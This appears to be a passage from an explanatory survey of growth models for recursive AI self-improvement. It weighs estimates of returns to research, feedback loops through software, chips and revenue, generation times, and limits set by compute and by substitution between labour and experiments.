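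χ may also fall as the volume of work rises, because human review and experiments become bottlenecks. And even with a constant χ, amplification can end when a research approach runs out of room. In Burtsev's example, the rate of hardening is 2 at the start, 4 halfway to the limit and 10 when 80% of the way there. A realised gain of 6 would give ratios of 3, 1.5 and 0.6, so the growth would feed itself for most of the way and then stop doing so. A major scientific or architectural advance could move the limit further out, which in the language of tools means opening new levels.

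*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes similar "growth spurts" that end when one component reaches its limit. For example, if a kernel (a small program that performs a basic operation on a chip) already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, its efficiency can at most double. Parts that AI doesn't improve can also end a spurt. Suppose training a system requires two processes, each using 50 hours of compute. Making one ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 hours to 55, but making it a hundred times as efficient only cuts the total to 50.5.

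### Tools that help at every level

Tools that are useful at every level are the best reason to expect the gains to continue. Suppose the researcher gets a better AI assistant that makes her 10% more productive at writing summaries, scripts, the generator and everything above it. A 10% gain at one level would raise output by 10%, but in her nine-level plan for 24 months the gain applies nine times, which multiplies output by 1.1⁹, or about 2.4. In an 18-level plan, it multiplies output by about 5.6. A general tool helps more as the chain gets longer, so it can offset some of the losses from depth.

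This argument fits AI better than it fits most earlier tools, because the same model can write code, design an experiment and criticise the results. If its successors are better at all of these, c itself rises, and a researcher doesn't have to find a new kind of tool for each level.

There is some evidence that AI agents can make tools that are useful for later tasks. In *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026), agents saved some skills for whole tasks and others for smaller subtasks. On one benchmark, agents retrieved the average subtask skill in 3.2 later groups of tasks, compared with 1.4 for the average whole-task skill. The difference was smaller on the other two benchmarks. But frequent reuse doesn't necessarily mean a large benefit. Agents usually retrieved code skills at least as often as text skills, yet gained less from them.

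*Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (2026) reports a larger shift when language models control a robot. In later rounds, tools that Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 had written for themselves generated over 96% of their actions. To organise a table, Opus combined a movement tool from a box-packing task with a remembered lesson about grasping from a tool-storage task. This is good evidence of reuse across related tasks, but it doesn't show that tools written in the tenth round add as much as those written in the first, which exponential growth would require.

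### Running out of improvements to make

A tool-builder also has to notice what to improve next. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) makes continued progress depend on this. In its simplest model, a worker improves a product in rounds, with probability γ of spotting an opportunity in each round. If the worker spots one, they put effort into it and gain a fixed amount of value; otherwise the process stops.

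If γ is 0.9, the process lasts ten rounds on average, nine of which bring an improvement. If each improvement has a net benefit of M, the expected total is γM/(1 − γ), or 9M. A tool such as design software raises M, because the worker gets more value from each opportunity or spends less effort on it, and doubling M doubles the total. But the software doesn't create more opportunities, and in the general version of the model γ falls from round to round as opportunities become harder to find.

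This model makes the big assumption that progress is additive. Suppose instead that every improvement multiplies output by m. With γ fixed at 0.9 and m = 1.1, average output ends up at ten times its starting level. With m = 1.12, the average is infinite, because output in the rare long runs grows faster than the probability of those runs shrinks. Yet more than half of all runs end before the seventh improvement, with output less than doubled. If γ keeps falling towards zero, as the general version allows, the average becomes finite again despite the compounding, because the process runs out of things to improve.

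Agrawal and colleagues assume that a tool doesn't change γ, but they acknowledge in a footnote that it could directly improve the ability to spot opportunities. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95 increases the expected number of improvements from 9 to 19, and at 0.99 the expected number is 99. Design software probably does little to raise γ, but an AI system that reads every experiment log and suggests what to try next might raise it a lot. It would then make each improvement more valuable and keep the process going for longer.

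### A simulation in which new projects keep opening

AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's *Simulation of technological progress (work in progress)* models a civilisation that completes research projects, each of which is a random list of tasks. Finishing a project lets the civilisation do old types of task faster, which speeds up other projects, or do new types of task, which makes more projects possible.

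Kokotajlo included several kinds of diminishing returns. Harder projects need exponentially more tasks, and the civilisation finishes the easy projects first. Each bonus draws random new speeds for some tasks, and a new speed is kept only if it is faster than the current best, so a task that is already fast takes more projects to improve.

Even so, the number of completed projects usually grew exponentially or faster. Sometimes it grew exponentially for a while and then shot up almost vertically. Stagnation happened only very early in a run. The explosive growth didn't seem to need a growing research budget, since it also appeared when the civilisation could work on only 100 projects at a time, a restriction Kokotajlo had expected to slow progress a lot. Growth also continued when better technology couldn't speed up a substantial share of the tasks.

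This fits the algebra well. Diminishing returns on one kind of task needn't end the growth if each finished project opens others. But Kokotajlo built the supply of further projects into the simulation, so the result doesn't show whether the real world has one. Commenters on *Simulation of technological progress (work in progress)* raised a related objection. One pointed out that the model has no time scale, so stagnation could arrive next year or in 100,000 years.

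Kokotajlo worried that the simulation's results might depend on hastily chosen probability distributions. Suppose a program draws task speeds from an exponential distribution with an average of 1. The best of 1,000 draws will average about 7.5, which makes tasks several times faster. If the program instead draws the time per task from the same distribution, the shortest of 1,000 draws will average a thousandth of the usual time, which makes tasks about a thousand times faster. A programmer could easily treat the two choices as interchangeable. Kokotajlo had also done only a handful of runs and hadn't tried hard to build a version that grows and then stagnates, so the simulation is better as a demonstration that compounding can survive several kinds of diminishing returns than as evidence that it will.

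### Lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) sets three conditions for recursive self-improvement to produce an explosion. The models must be able to keep improving themselves, each generation must bring bigger improvements than the last, and the loop must keep running without losing efficiency. Lambert expects friction to undermine all three, so that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

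One source of friction is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a model's error on a single test, but a better score doesn't always make the model more useful to users. Good researchers also have to balance many measures at once. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things.

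Extra agents also help less and less. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some people can make use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert illustrates this with Amdahl's law, under which the part of a job that can't run in parallel limits the speed-up from adding workers. If 90% of the work can be divided up, ten agents finish it about 5 times as fast, 100 agents about 9 times and 10,000 agents still not quite 10 times. Lambert expects company politics to slow progress too, though less, because people will still decide which projects get expensive compute.

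These frictions affect growth differently. Diminishing returns to more agents resemble diminishing returns on a single tool, which leave growth exponential as long as new levels keep opening. A constant loss at each level does the same, so progress can be "lossy" without being linear. For progress to become linear, new levels must become scarce or weak, and Lambert argues that they will. AI is automating engineering first and basic model research next, but Lambert sees no simple third step, because it would require coordinating thousands of agents or making more novel discoveries, such as a new paradigm for AI.

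AI systems could get better at the things that now hold them back. If they learn to choose research directions and coordinate one another, a person no longer has to supply 300 tasks a day. Under Amdahl's law, raising the share of work that can run in parallel from 90% to 99% raises the maximum speed-up from 10 times to 100 times. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) offers some support, reporting that every capability the company could measure, including fuzzier ones such as code quality, had followed the same curve so far, with no sign of a bend. But the company also warned that speeding up one part of a process often just moves the bottleneck elsewhere.

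The lack of a bend in the curve so far is only weak evidence against Lambert, who expected 2026 to feel like a huge step forward and whose argument concerns what comes after. The ten-level chain also shows no sign of its limit until the researcher has used up the levels. A better test would be whether AI systems can find research directions that people hadn't already given them, and whether those directions produce gains as large as the earlier ones did.

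## Growth models in which AI output feeds back into AI research

In the chain described so far, all the effort comes from outside. The researcher's tools make her time more productive but don't add to it. AI systems can increase the effort available, because a better system can do research itself and earn money to fund more research. With that feedback, growth can be hyperbolic even if improvements keep getting harder to find.

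### Output that pays for effort

The simplest change to the fixed-price model is to let each tool speed up the building of the next. If the first tool takes a month and each later one takes half as long as the last, the build times of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on add up to two months, much as the doublings in Yudkowsky's chip example add up to 36. Ord credits a model of this kind to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI systems taking over the work of making computers faster. The total is still finite when the savings are much smaller. It is ten months if each tool takes 10% less time than the last, and 100 months if each takes 1% less.

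Output in the product model can also grow explosively if it pays for more effort, and two levels are enough. Suppose the researcher sells her summaries, and each unit (400 summarised logs) pays for one month of work. In the first year she spends six months on scripts and six on summaries, which gives 36 units. Those pay for 36 months of work, enough for three people in the second year. They produce 18 × 18 = 324 units, enough for 27 people in the third year. The fourth year has 2,187 people and the fifth about 14 million. With only one level, 12 months of work would pay for another 12 months, and output would not grow.

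The project must start with enough work to grow. With two levels, T months of work produce T²/4 units. If each unit provides one month of further work, the project grows only if T is above 4. If each unit provided only a tenth of a month, the threshold would be 40 months. The 36 units from the first year would then provide 3.6 months of work, and the project would shrink.

Because she reinvests once a year, the number of people stays finite however many years go by. If she could reinvest continuously, effort would rise at a rate proportional to T². This is the growth equation with p = 2, whose solution reaches infinity at a finite date.

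The result also depends on how well output converts into effort. If she sells many more summaries, buyers will pay less for each one. Suppose her revenue rises only with the square root of her output. With two levels, next year's effort is then proportional to T instead of T², so it can grow exponentially but no faster. A third level would restore the faster growth, because the square root of T³ is T^1.5.

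According to World Commerce Review, growth across a whole economy is explosive when each dollar spent on running AI models ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, but outside investment still covers most of their spending. For now, a better model brings in more funding largely by changing what investors expect.

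### The research equation

AI output can also add to research effort without earning any money, because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. Most economic models of this loop build on the work of the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 described how research effort turns into better technology. With A for algorithmic efficiency and E for research effort, the equation is

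(dA/dt)/A = E^λ × A^(−β)

The left-hand side is the growth rate of A. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make A grow twice as fast. λ is usually lower because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling their number makes A grow only 41% faster. The exponent β (beta) determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same team makes A grow half as fast once A has quadrupled.

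If humans do all the research and their number stays the same, any β above zero makes growth slow down. Now suppose AI systems take over all of the research on a fixed stock of chips. E is then proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises with A if λ is greater than β, or in other words if

r = λ/β > 1

This ratio is called the returns to research. In the earlier equation dA/dt = kA^p, the exponent p is equal to 1 + λ − β, so r above 1 is the same thing as p above 1. (Ord uses the letter r for that exponent, which is a different number.)

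Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives an example in which each doubling of efficiency takes three times as much research as the last, so r is about 0.63. The doublings take 2 months, 3 months and then 4.5 months, so progress keeps slowing. In the variations on Yudkowsky's chip example, r is about 1.7 when each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, and 1 when it takes twice as much.

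Hoffman's cases, which are based on Bostrom's idea of recalcitrance, can also be expressed as values of r. With λ = 1, constant recalcitrance corresponds to r = 1, and recalcitrance that rises in proportion to intelligence corresponds to r = 1/2.

The research equation allows constant multipliers to continue forever only if β = 0, meaning ideas never get harder to find. The fixed-price model implied this, because a researcher working at a steady pace got the same percentage growth forever. If β is zero, even a tiny λ produces a blow-up once output feeds back into research effort. But β is well above zero in most of the historical record. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites evidence that industries from farming to semiconductors, as well as software, have needed more and more research to sustain steady growth. For an AI explosion to happen, AI research effort therefore has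 to grow fast enough to outpace the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but not how quickly. Suppose the first doubling takes a month and r = 3. If λ = 1 and β = 1/3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and the formula reaches infinity after 2.7 months. If λ = 0.3 and β = 0.1, r is still 3, but each doubling takes 87% as long as the last, and the formula reaches infinity after 7.7 months. Crowding among AI researchers can therefore delay that point without preventing it.

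### Estimating r from past progress

Researchers can estimate r before AI systems do all the research by comparing past growth in algorithmic efficiency with past growth in research effort. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, the added effort must exactly offset the added difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. This makes r the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency doubled three times while effort doubled twice, r would be 1.5. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this as the conventional approach.

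Forethought collects estimates of r that Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, made for five fields. The last two columns of the table show what each value would imply if AI systems did all the research, the first doubling took a month, λ was 1, and r stayed constant.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
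| Computer chess | 0.8 | 119% | 25 months |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 94% | 7.7 months |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 82% | 4.8 months |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 77% | 4.0 months |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 3.5 | 61% | 2.5 months |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about 1,000. Even under the chess estimate, where progress slows down, they take about two years. So an r below 1 doesn't rule out a fast takeoff if AI systems start out doing research very quickly.

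Forethought considers the image recognition estimate the most relevant of the five to cutting-edge AI. But it ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, which covers everything from a gradual slowdown to an explosion. Forethought also says a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI put r for language models at least as high.

Those estimates have some problems. The image recognition study used the number of researchers in the field as a measure of effort, so a change in their average ability would distort the result. It also measured the compute needed to train a system, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run a trained system. Finally, it counted only efficiency gains. Forethought argues that new capabilities matter much more, so r could be higher than these estimates.

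A more recent estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts r at about 1. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. But the estimates of efficiency growth that the paper lists vary a lot. If effort tripled each year in every case, they would imply these values of r:

| Annual gain in algorithmic efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (initial training of small models) | 0.4 |
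| 2.5 times (initial training of frontier models) | 0.8 |
| 3 times (initial training) | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times (all stages of training) | 1.1 |
| 10 times (all stages of training) | 2.1 |

The gap between small and frontier models is a problem for the whole method. If many of the gains appear only at larger scales, some past algorithmic progress depended on growing compute, and r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

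Recent research effort is also hard to measure. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than before, the old ratio no longer applies, and a new one would be misleading until progress settles to a steady rate.

It would be hard to justify much confidence either way from these numbers.

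Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that the software loop alone can sustain accelerating progress. That seems fair, since the evidence falls on both sides of 1.

### Loops through chips and money

Besides improving software, AI could speed up AI research by designing better chips or earning the money to make more of them. Forethought is more confident in these two feedback loops than in the software one, giving odds of about 65% that better chip technology could sustain acceleration by itself and about 80% that greater chip production could. The loops would also reinforce one another.

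*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Suppose a 1% improvement in either software or chips raises the rate of progress in that sector by 0.6% and in the other by 0.5%. If only one sector improved, its growth would slow down, because 0.6 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1%, each one's rate of progress rises by 1.1%, and growth accelerates. With many sectors, the test is whether the dominant eigenvalue of a table of these effects, which measures their combined strength, is greater than 1.

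Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas. In their simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if tasks are automated fast enough.

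The 5% figure is strikingly small, but the simulation also assumes that AI has fully automated software research. The simulation is therefore better evidence that modest automation elsewhere can change the outcome than that this change will happen within six years of today.

In one of the economic loops, a more capable model brings in more revenue, which developers spend on compute and data to train a still more capable model, even without better algorithms. This loop is likely to be slower than the software loop, since companies have to build chips and data centres, but it means that acceleration depends less on r alone. With an r of 0.8, progress could still accelerate if the other loops made up the difference.

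### Whether the loops are strong enough yet

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates the strength of a feedback loop by multiplying the elasticities along it. Suppose a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes AI systems 2% more capable, each 1% of capability adds 0.4% to research effort, and each 1% of effort eventually adds 1% to efficiency. The original 1% gain then produces a further gain of 2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.8%, which is too small to sustain acceleration. Because the elasticities are multiplied, a single low one can make the loop too weak, so fully automating research isn't sufficient for sustained acceleration.

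The paper sets r to 1 and measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one scale. On that scale, the link from algorithmic efficiency to capability has a strength of about 6.5, so the product exceeds 1 only if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would need to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

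The last link is the hardest to measure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster, but in a later survey Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Even if that is right, their productivity rose by only 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

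The paper concludes that the loops were not yet strong enough in September 2026 for self-sustaining acceleration, though they appeared to be strengthening. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and labour is only one input to research, so the true gain per point may be well below 9%, which supports this conclusion.

But the conclusion is sensitive to r and reverses once r exceeds about 1.8. With r at 2.1, the value implied by the highest estimate of efficiency growth, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, so 9% would be enough. The 9% is also an average. If the gain per point had risen steadily from zero, the latest points would be worth about 18%. According to the paper, the gain is probably rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The paper's result is therefore a reasonable estimate for the past two years, but weak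 evidence against acceleration in the next two.

### How long each round takes

Most of these models treat feedback as continuous, but a company has to design, train and test a new AI system before the system can help build the next. Ord calls the length of this cycle the "generation time" and argues that it determines whether growth can approach infinity at a finite date.

The project of the researcher who reinvests once a year grows extremely fast, but its capability never becomes infinite in finite time, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. Such a blow-up requires that all the rounds together take a finite time and that capability grow without limit from round to round. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, so there is no blow-up however much each round adds. If it takes 1/n² years, all the rounds fit into about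 20 months, and adding one unit of capability per round is enough for a blow-up.

Ord concludes that this kind of growth is harder to achieve than the economic models suggest, because generation times probably can't approach zero. Some loops are very short, such as an AI system rewriting the software around itself, but Ord expects these to run out of improvements quickly unless the model also gets better. Training a new model takes months, and designing a successor to today's chipmaking machines could take decades.

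On the path Ord considers most plausible, progress begins at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and growth speeds up. Once generation times can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, at a faster rate, and eventually levels off as AI approaches some limit.

The difference between this path and a true blow-up may not matter much for takeoff speed. Suppose each generation doubles capability, and the time per generation falls from six months to one month and stays there. Growth is exponential again, but capability now rises 4,096-fold a year instead of fourfold. Ord makes a similar point about a simple tenfold speed-up, which would produce a decade of progress each year without changing the shape of the curve.

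Burtsev's ratio is closely related to r. Without a feedback delay, and with capability measured on a logarithmic scale, the gain that gets through corresponds to λ and the increasing difficulty of research to β. Burtsev also finds that delay limits the speed of amplification. If the ratio is 1.5 and an improvement takes half a year to feed back into research, its effect can't double faster than about every ten months, however much a company spends. Halving the delay would halve the minimum doubling time.

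Burtsev's model also allows improvements to spread between laboratories. Several laboratories can each be below the threshold of 1 while the group is above it, for the same reason that software and chips can accelerate together when neither could alone. Measurements inside one company could therefore miss a feedback loop that spans the industry.

Feedback below the threshold can still speed up AI progress substantially. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the ratio never reaches 1, yet feedback brings human-level AI forward by 2.7 years and superintelligence by about 22 years. Burtsev chose the parameters to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, not to forecast dates, because nobody has measured the most important parameters.

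Researchers disagree somewhat about how much such measurements could settle. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* says that estimating and tracking the loop's strength is arguably the most important empirical task for judging whether self-sustaining acceleration will occur. Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on how returns behave at levels nobody has reached. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% looks explosive, but a quantity that kept growing in this pattern would never become infinite at a finite date. The two positions are compatible if the measurements are used to judge whether progress is speeding up now. A reading above 1 would be important even if it couldn't show how far the acceleration would go.

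### Improving only what researchers can measure

Another objection is that automated research may improve only what it can measure, which extends Lambert's point about test scores. An AI system has much less feedback to work from when the aim is good judgement or the ability to learn an unfamiliar job. The loop might then produce systems that are superb at optimising algorithms but not much better than their predecessors at anything else.

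*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* represents this by separating narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow capabilities have to improve for the loop to keep running. Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles in 12 months, then in 9, then in 6.75, but the three doublings raise broad capabilities by 20%, 10% and 5%. Efficiency grows faster with each doubling, while growth in broad capabilities slows from about 1.5% a month to 0.7%.

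Ord also points out that if the average time between an AI system's mistakes on some task rises to infinity, the system has reached 100% accuracy on that task. It may still be unable to do other things, even though the curve looks like an explosion. The choice of scale can also change the apparent shape of growth. A chess program that gains 100 points a year on the Elo rating scale is improving linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by about 78% a year.

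The main reply is that narrow progress may spill over into other tasks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that a system trying to do better on benchmarks might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while in use. Either would help with many tasks that have no clear score. The narrow area could also be large, including software, much of mathematics and other work that is easy to check.

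This reply shows only how a narrow acceleration could become a broad one. According to the paper, a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, with breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry but slow progress in messier fields. That would strengthen the economic loops less, because revenue depends mostly on broad capabilities. AI research would then have to keep accelerating largely on the chips that companies could already afford.

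## Compute and waiting time as limits on compounding

AI companies need chips to test ideas and train the next system as well as to run AI researchers, but the feedback models discussed so far mainly cover the last use. Having more researchers doesn't create more chips. The researcher with the logs could build a perfect chain of tools and still have nothing to summarise if nobody had the compute to run the experiments.

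### Three uses of compute

A company that automates its research has to divide its chips among three jobs. Inference compute runs the AI workers that read papers, write code and plan experiments. Experimental compute tests their ideas, often by training smaller models. Training compute produces the next full-sized system.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share spent on final runs at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024 (about $500 million of $5 billion), and at 12.3% and 22.6% for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest of OpenAI's R&D compute spending went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other R&D. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a slightly smaller share of the actual computation than of the spending.

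AI workers may be the easiest of the three to supply. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. One percent of that would be at least 330,000 agents. But a chip running an agent can't run an experiment at the same time, so a company could end up with hundreds of thousands of AI researchers waiting for chips to run their experiments.

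### How well labour can replace compute

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose a laboratory's research input depends equally on labour, L, and experimental compute, K, and both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, research input is

2KL/(K + L)

If compute stays fixed, doubling labour raises research input from 1 to 1.33. Ten times as much labour raises it to 1.82, and a thousand times as much raises it to just under 2. Even unlimited labour would only double it, because all the researchers would share the same experiments.

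An elasticity of 1 gives the Cobb-Douglas form, which in this case is √(KL). A hundred times as much labour then gives ten times as much research input, and there is no ceiling on research input as labour grows. With an elasticity above 1, enough labour can make up for almost any shortage of compute.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
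| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 17.6 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 31.6 | No limit |

According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimates from the wider economy put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at about 0.45 to 0.87. If these applied to AI research, software progress on the same chips would reach a maximum of somewhere between about 2 and 100 times today's speed. But the estimates often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, so using them to predict the effect of a thousandfold increase in labour means extrapolating far beyond the data.

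The elasticity also affects whether progress can speed itself up. The earlier threshold of 1 for r depends on research effort rising in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. With an elasticity of 1 and equal shares, effort rises only with the square root of efficiency, so r has to be above 2. If compute's share is two-thirds, r has to be above 3. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, use roughly that share and find that it cuts the effective returns to research about threefold, to below 1.

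If compute is fixed and the elasticity is below 1, research input eventually levels off while ideas keep getting harder to find. Progress therefore slows in the end, however high r is, though it could speed up a lot first.

### Estimating the elasticity for AI research

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from how compute per researcher at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to relative prices between 2014 and 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, companies should buy much more compute per researcher if it can easily replace them, and only slightly more if it can't.

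Using 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means that a company uses about six times as much compute per researcher when wages double relative to the price of compute. They also tried a version that counts "near-frontier" experiments, which are close in size to the company's largest training runs, instead of raw compute, and got an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

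The results differ so much because compute got cheaper while near-frontier experiments got more expensive. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute and a company uses six times as much compute per researcher, but its largest training run grows tenfold. A near-frontier experiment then costs five times as much relative to wages, and the company can run 40% fewer of them per researcher. The company has shifted heavily toward compute as it got cheaper, but its experiments per researcher fell by only 40% when their relative price rose fivefold, which implies an elasticity of about 0.3.

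The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. A different constant ratio wouldn't change the estimates, but a ratio that changed over the decade could make both wrong. The assumption is a bigger problem for the near-frontier version, because it implies that each company could always run the same number of near-frontier experiments. Once that version controls for training compute, the only variation left to explain is in how many people each company employed.

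The raw-compute version also has a problem, because accounting for the size of training runs changed the elasticity enormously. If that version were right, the elasticity should have stayed the same. Averaging the two numbers wouldn't help, since they measure different things.

A year later, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose authors include Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive. It proposes that AI companies assign teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Without such data, modellers often assume an elasticity of 1, as Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson did in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022).

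### Bottlenecks among research tasks

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) applies the same idea to the tasks that make up research. (The research equation comes from a different Jones, Charles.) In one example, machines account for a third of research spending, people account for the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If the machines became infinitely productive, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. Unlimited machine output would make it 1.5 times as fast, and spending the money saved on more people would multiply that by another 1.5. If AI did only half of the machines' tasks, with microscopes and other equipment doing the rest, research would go only 44% faster.

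Taking over more tasks speeds up research much more than getting better at the same ones. Infinitely capable AI could make research 4 times as fast if it took over a quarter of the human tasks, and 225 times as fast if it took over 90%. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to take over about half of the human tasks, even if it did them infinitely well. If it took over 80%, machines would need to be only about ten times as productive as they are now to reach that same tenfold speedup.

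Some evidence supports an elasticity this low. In an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated a typical value of about 0.5, though they looked at how people combine with one another, not with machines. Jones also points out that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. Jones expects much larger gains in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design, than in experimental fields, and AI research is a mixture of the two.

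In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models what happens if AI keeps taking over research tasks. The elasticity between tasks is 0.61, so the tasks that only humans can do limit overall progress, but they make up a shrinking share of the work. Tadepalli estimates that each time AI systems double the length of the tasks they can complete, they automate about 60% of the remaining human work. On recent trends, that is more than fast enough for progress to accelerate.

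The tighter limit in this model is efficiency, or how much work a unit of compute does on tasks that AI can already perform. The returns to research on efficiency are 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. When Tadepalli varies the inputs across plausible ranges, progress accelerates in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against treating this figure as a probability.

The exact elasticity accounts for only about 2% of the uncertainty in that result, because AI keeps taking over the tasks that are in short supply. AI can't replace experiments in the same way. Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI workers, so the 49% leaves out any shortage of chips for experiments or training.

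### Cheaper experiments and a moving frontier

Better algorithms let both AI workers and experiments run on less compute. If efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability on the same chips. Labour and experiments then grow together, so neither becomes a bottleneck, whatever the elasticity of substitution between them. Forethought considers this a serious flaw in the argument that fixed compute must stop an intelligence explosion.

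But useful experiments may have to grow along with the best systems. The Forethought report that collected the estimates of r, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), gives the example of a future company whose best system is the size of a GPT-12. The company might learn little from experiments on a system the size of GPT-3 and have to train something more like a GPT-10. If efficiency rises tenfold and a useful experiment also has to be ten times as large, the company can't run more experiments than before.

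The truth could easily be somewhere in between. Suppose the size of a useful experiment grows with the square root of efficiency. A hundredfold gain in efficiency then makes each experiment ten times as large but still allows ten times as many. If experiments are the limiting input, progress accelerates only if r is above 2, as in the Cobb-Douglas case with equal shares.

Researchers can sometimes learn a lot from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Forethought adds that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed, even though the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute. This is a good argument against an elasticity near zero, but it is based on the whole world's compute.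 A leading company may still have enough compute for many large experiments, since OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute in 2024 as on its final training runs.

Some improvements may not show up in small experiments. In a 2025 guest post for Epoch AI, Josephson treats this as a key point of disagreement about a software explosion. In February 2026, Epoch AI suggested that much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a few changes that help more at larger scales.

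*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses an extreme case to show how compute can limit the gains from better algorithms. In this case, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. With a quality of 100 and compute of 10, capability is 100. Raising quality to 1,000 changes nothing, while doubling compute raises capability to 400. The paper also offers a more hopeful explanation for the dependence on compute, that researchers found algorithms suited to large scales because companies kept scaling up. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have more reason to look for other kinds.

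Eth and Davidson lower their estimate of r to between about 0.5 and 2 if compute is fixed. Forethought's later note puts the elasticity most likely between 0.83 and 1, partly because lower values imply implausibly low speed limits. It cites eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as the best one instead of the typical one. Eight guesses are not much evidence, but they are hard to reconcile with a speed limit of twice the current pace.

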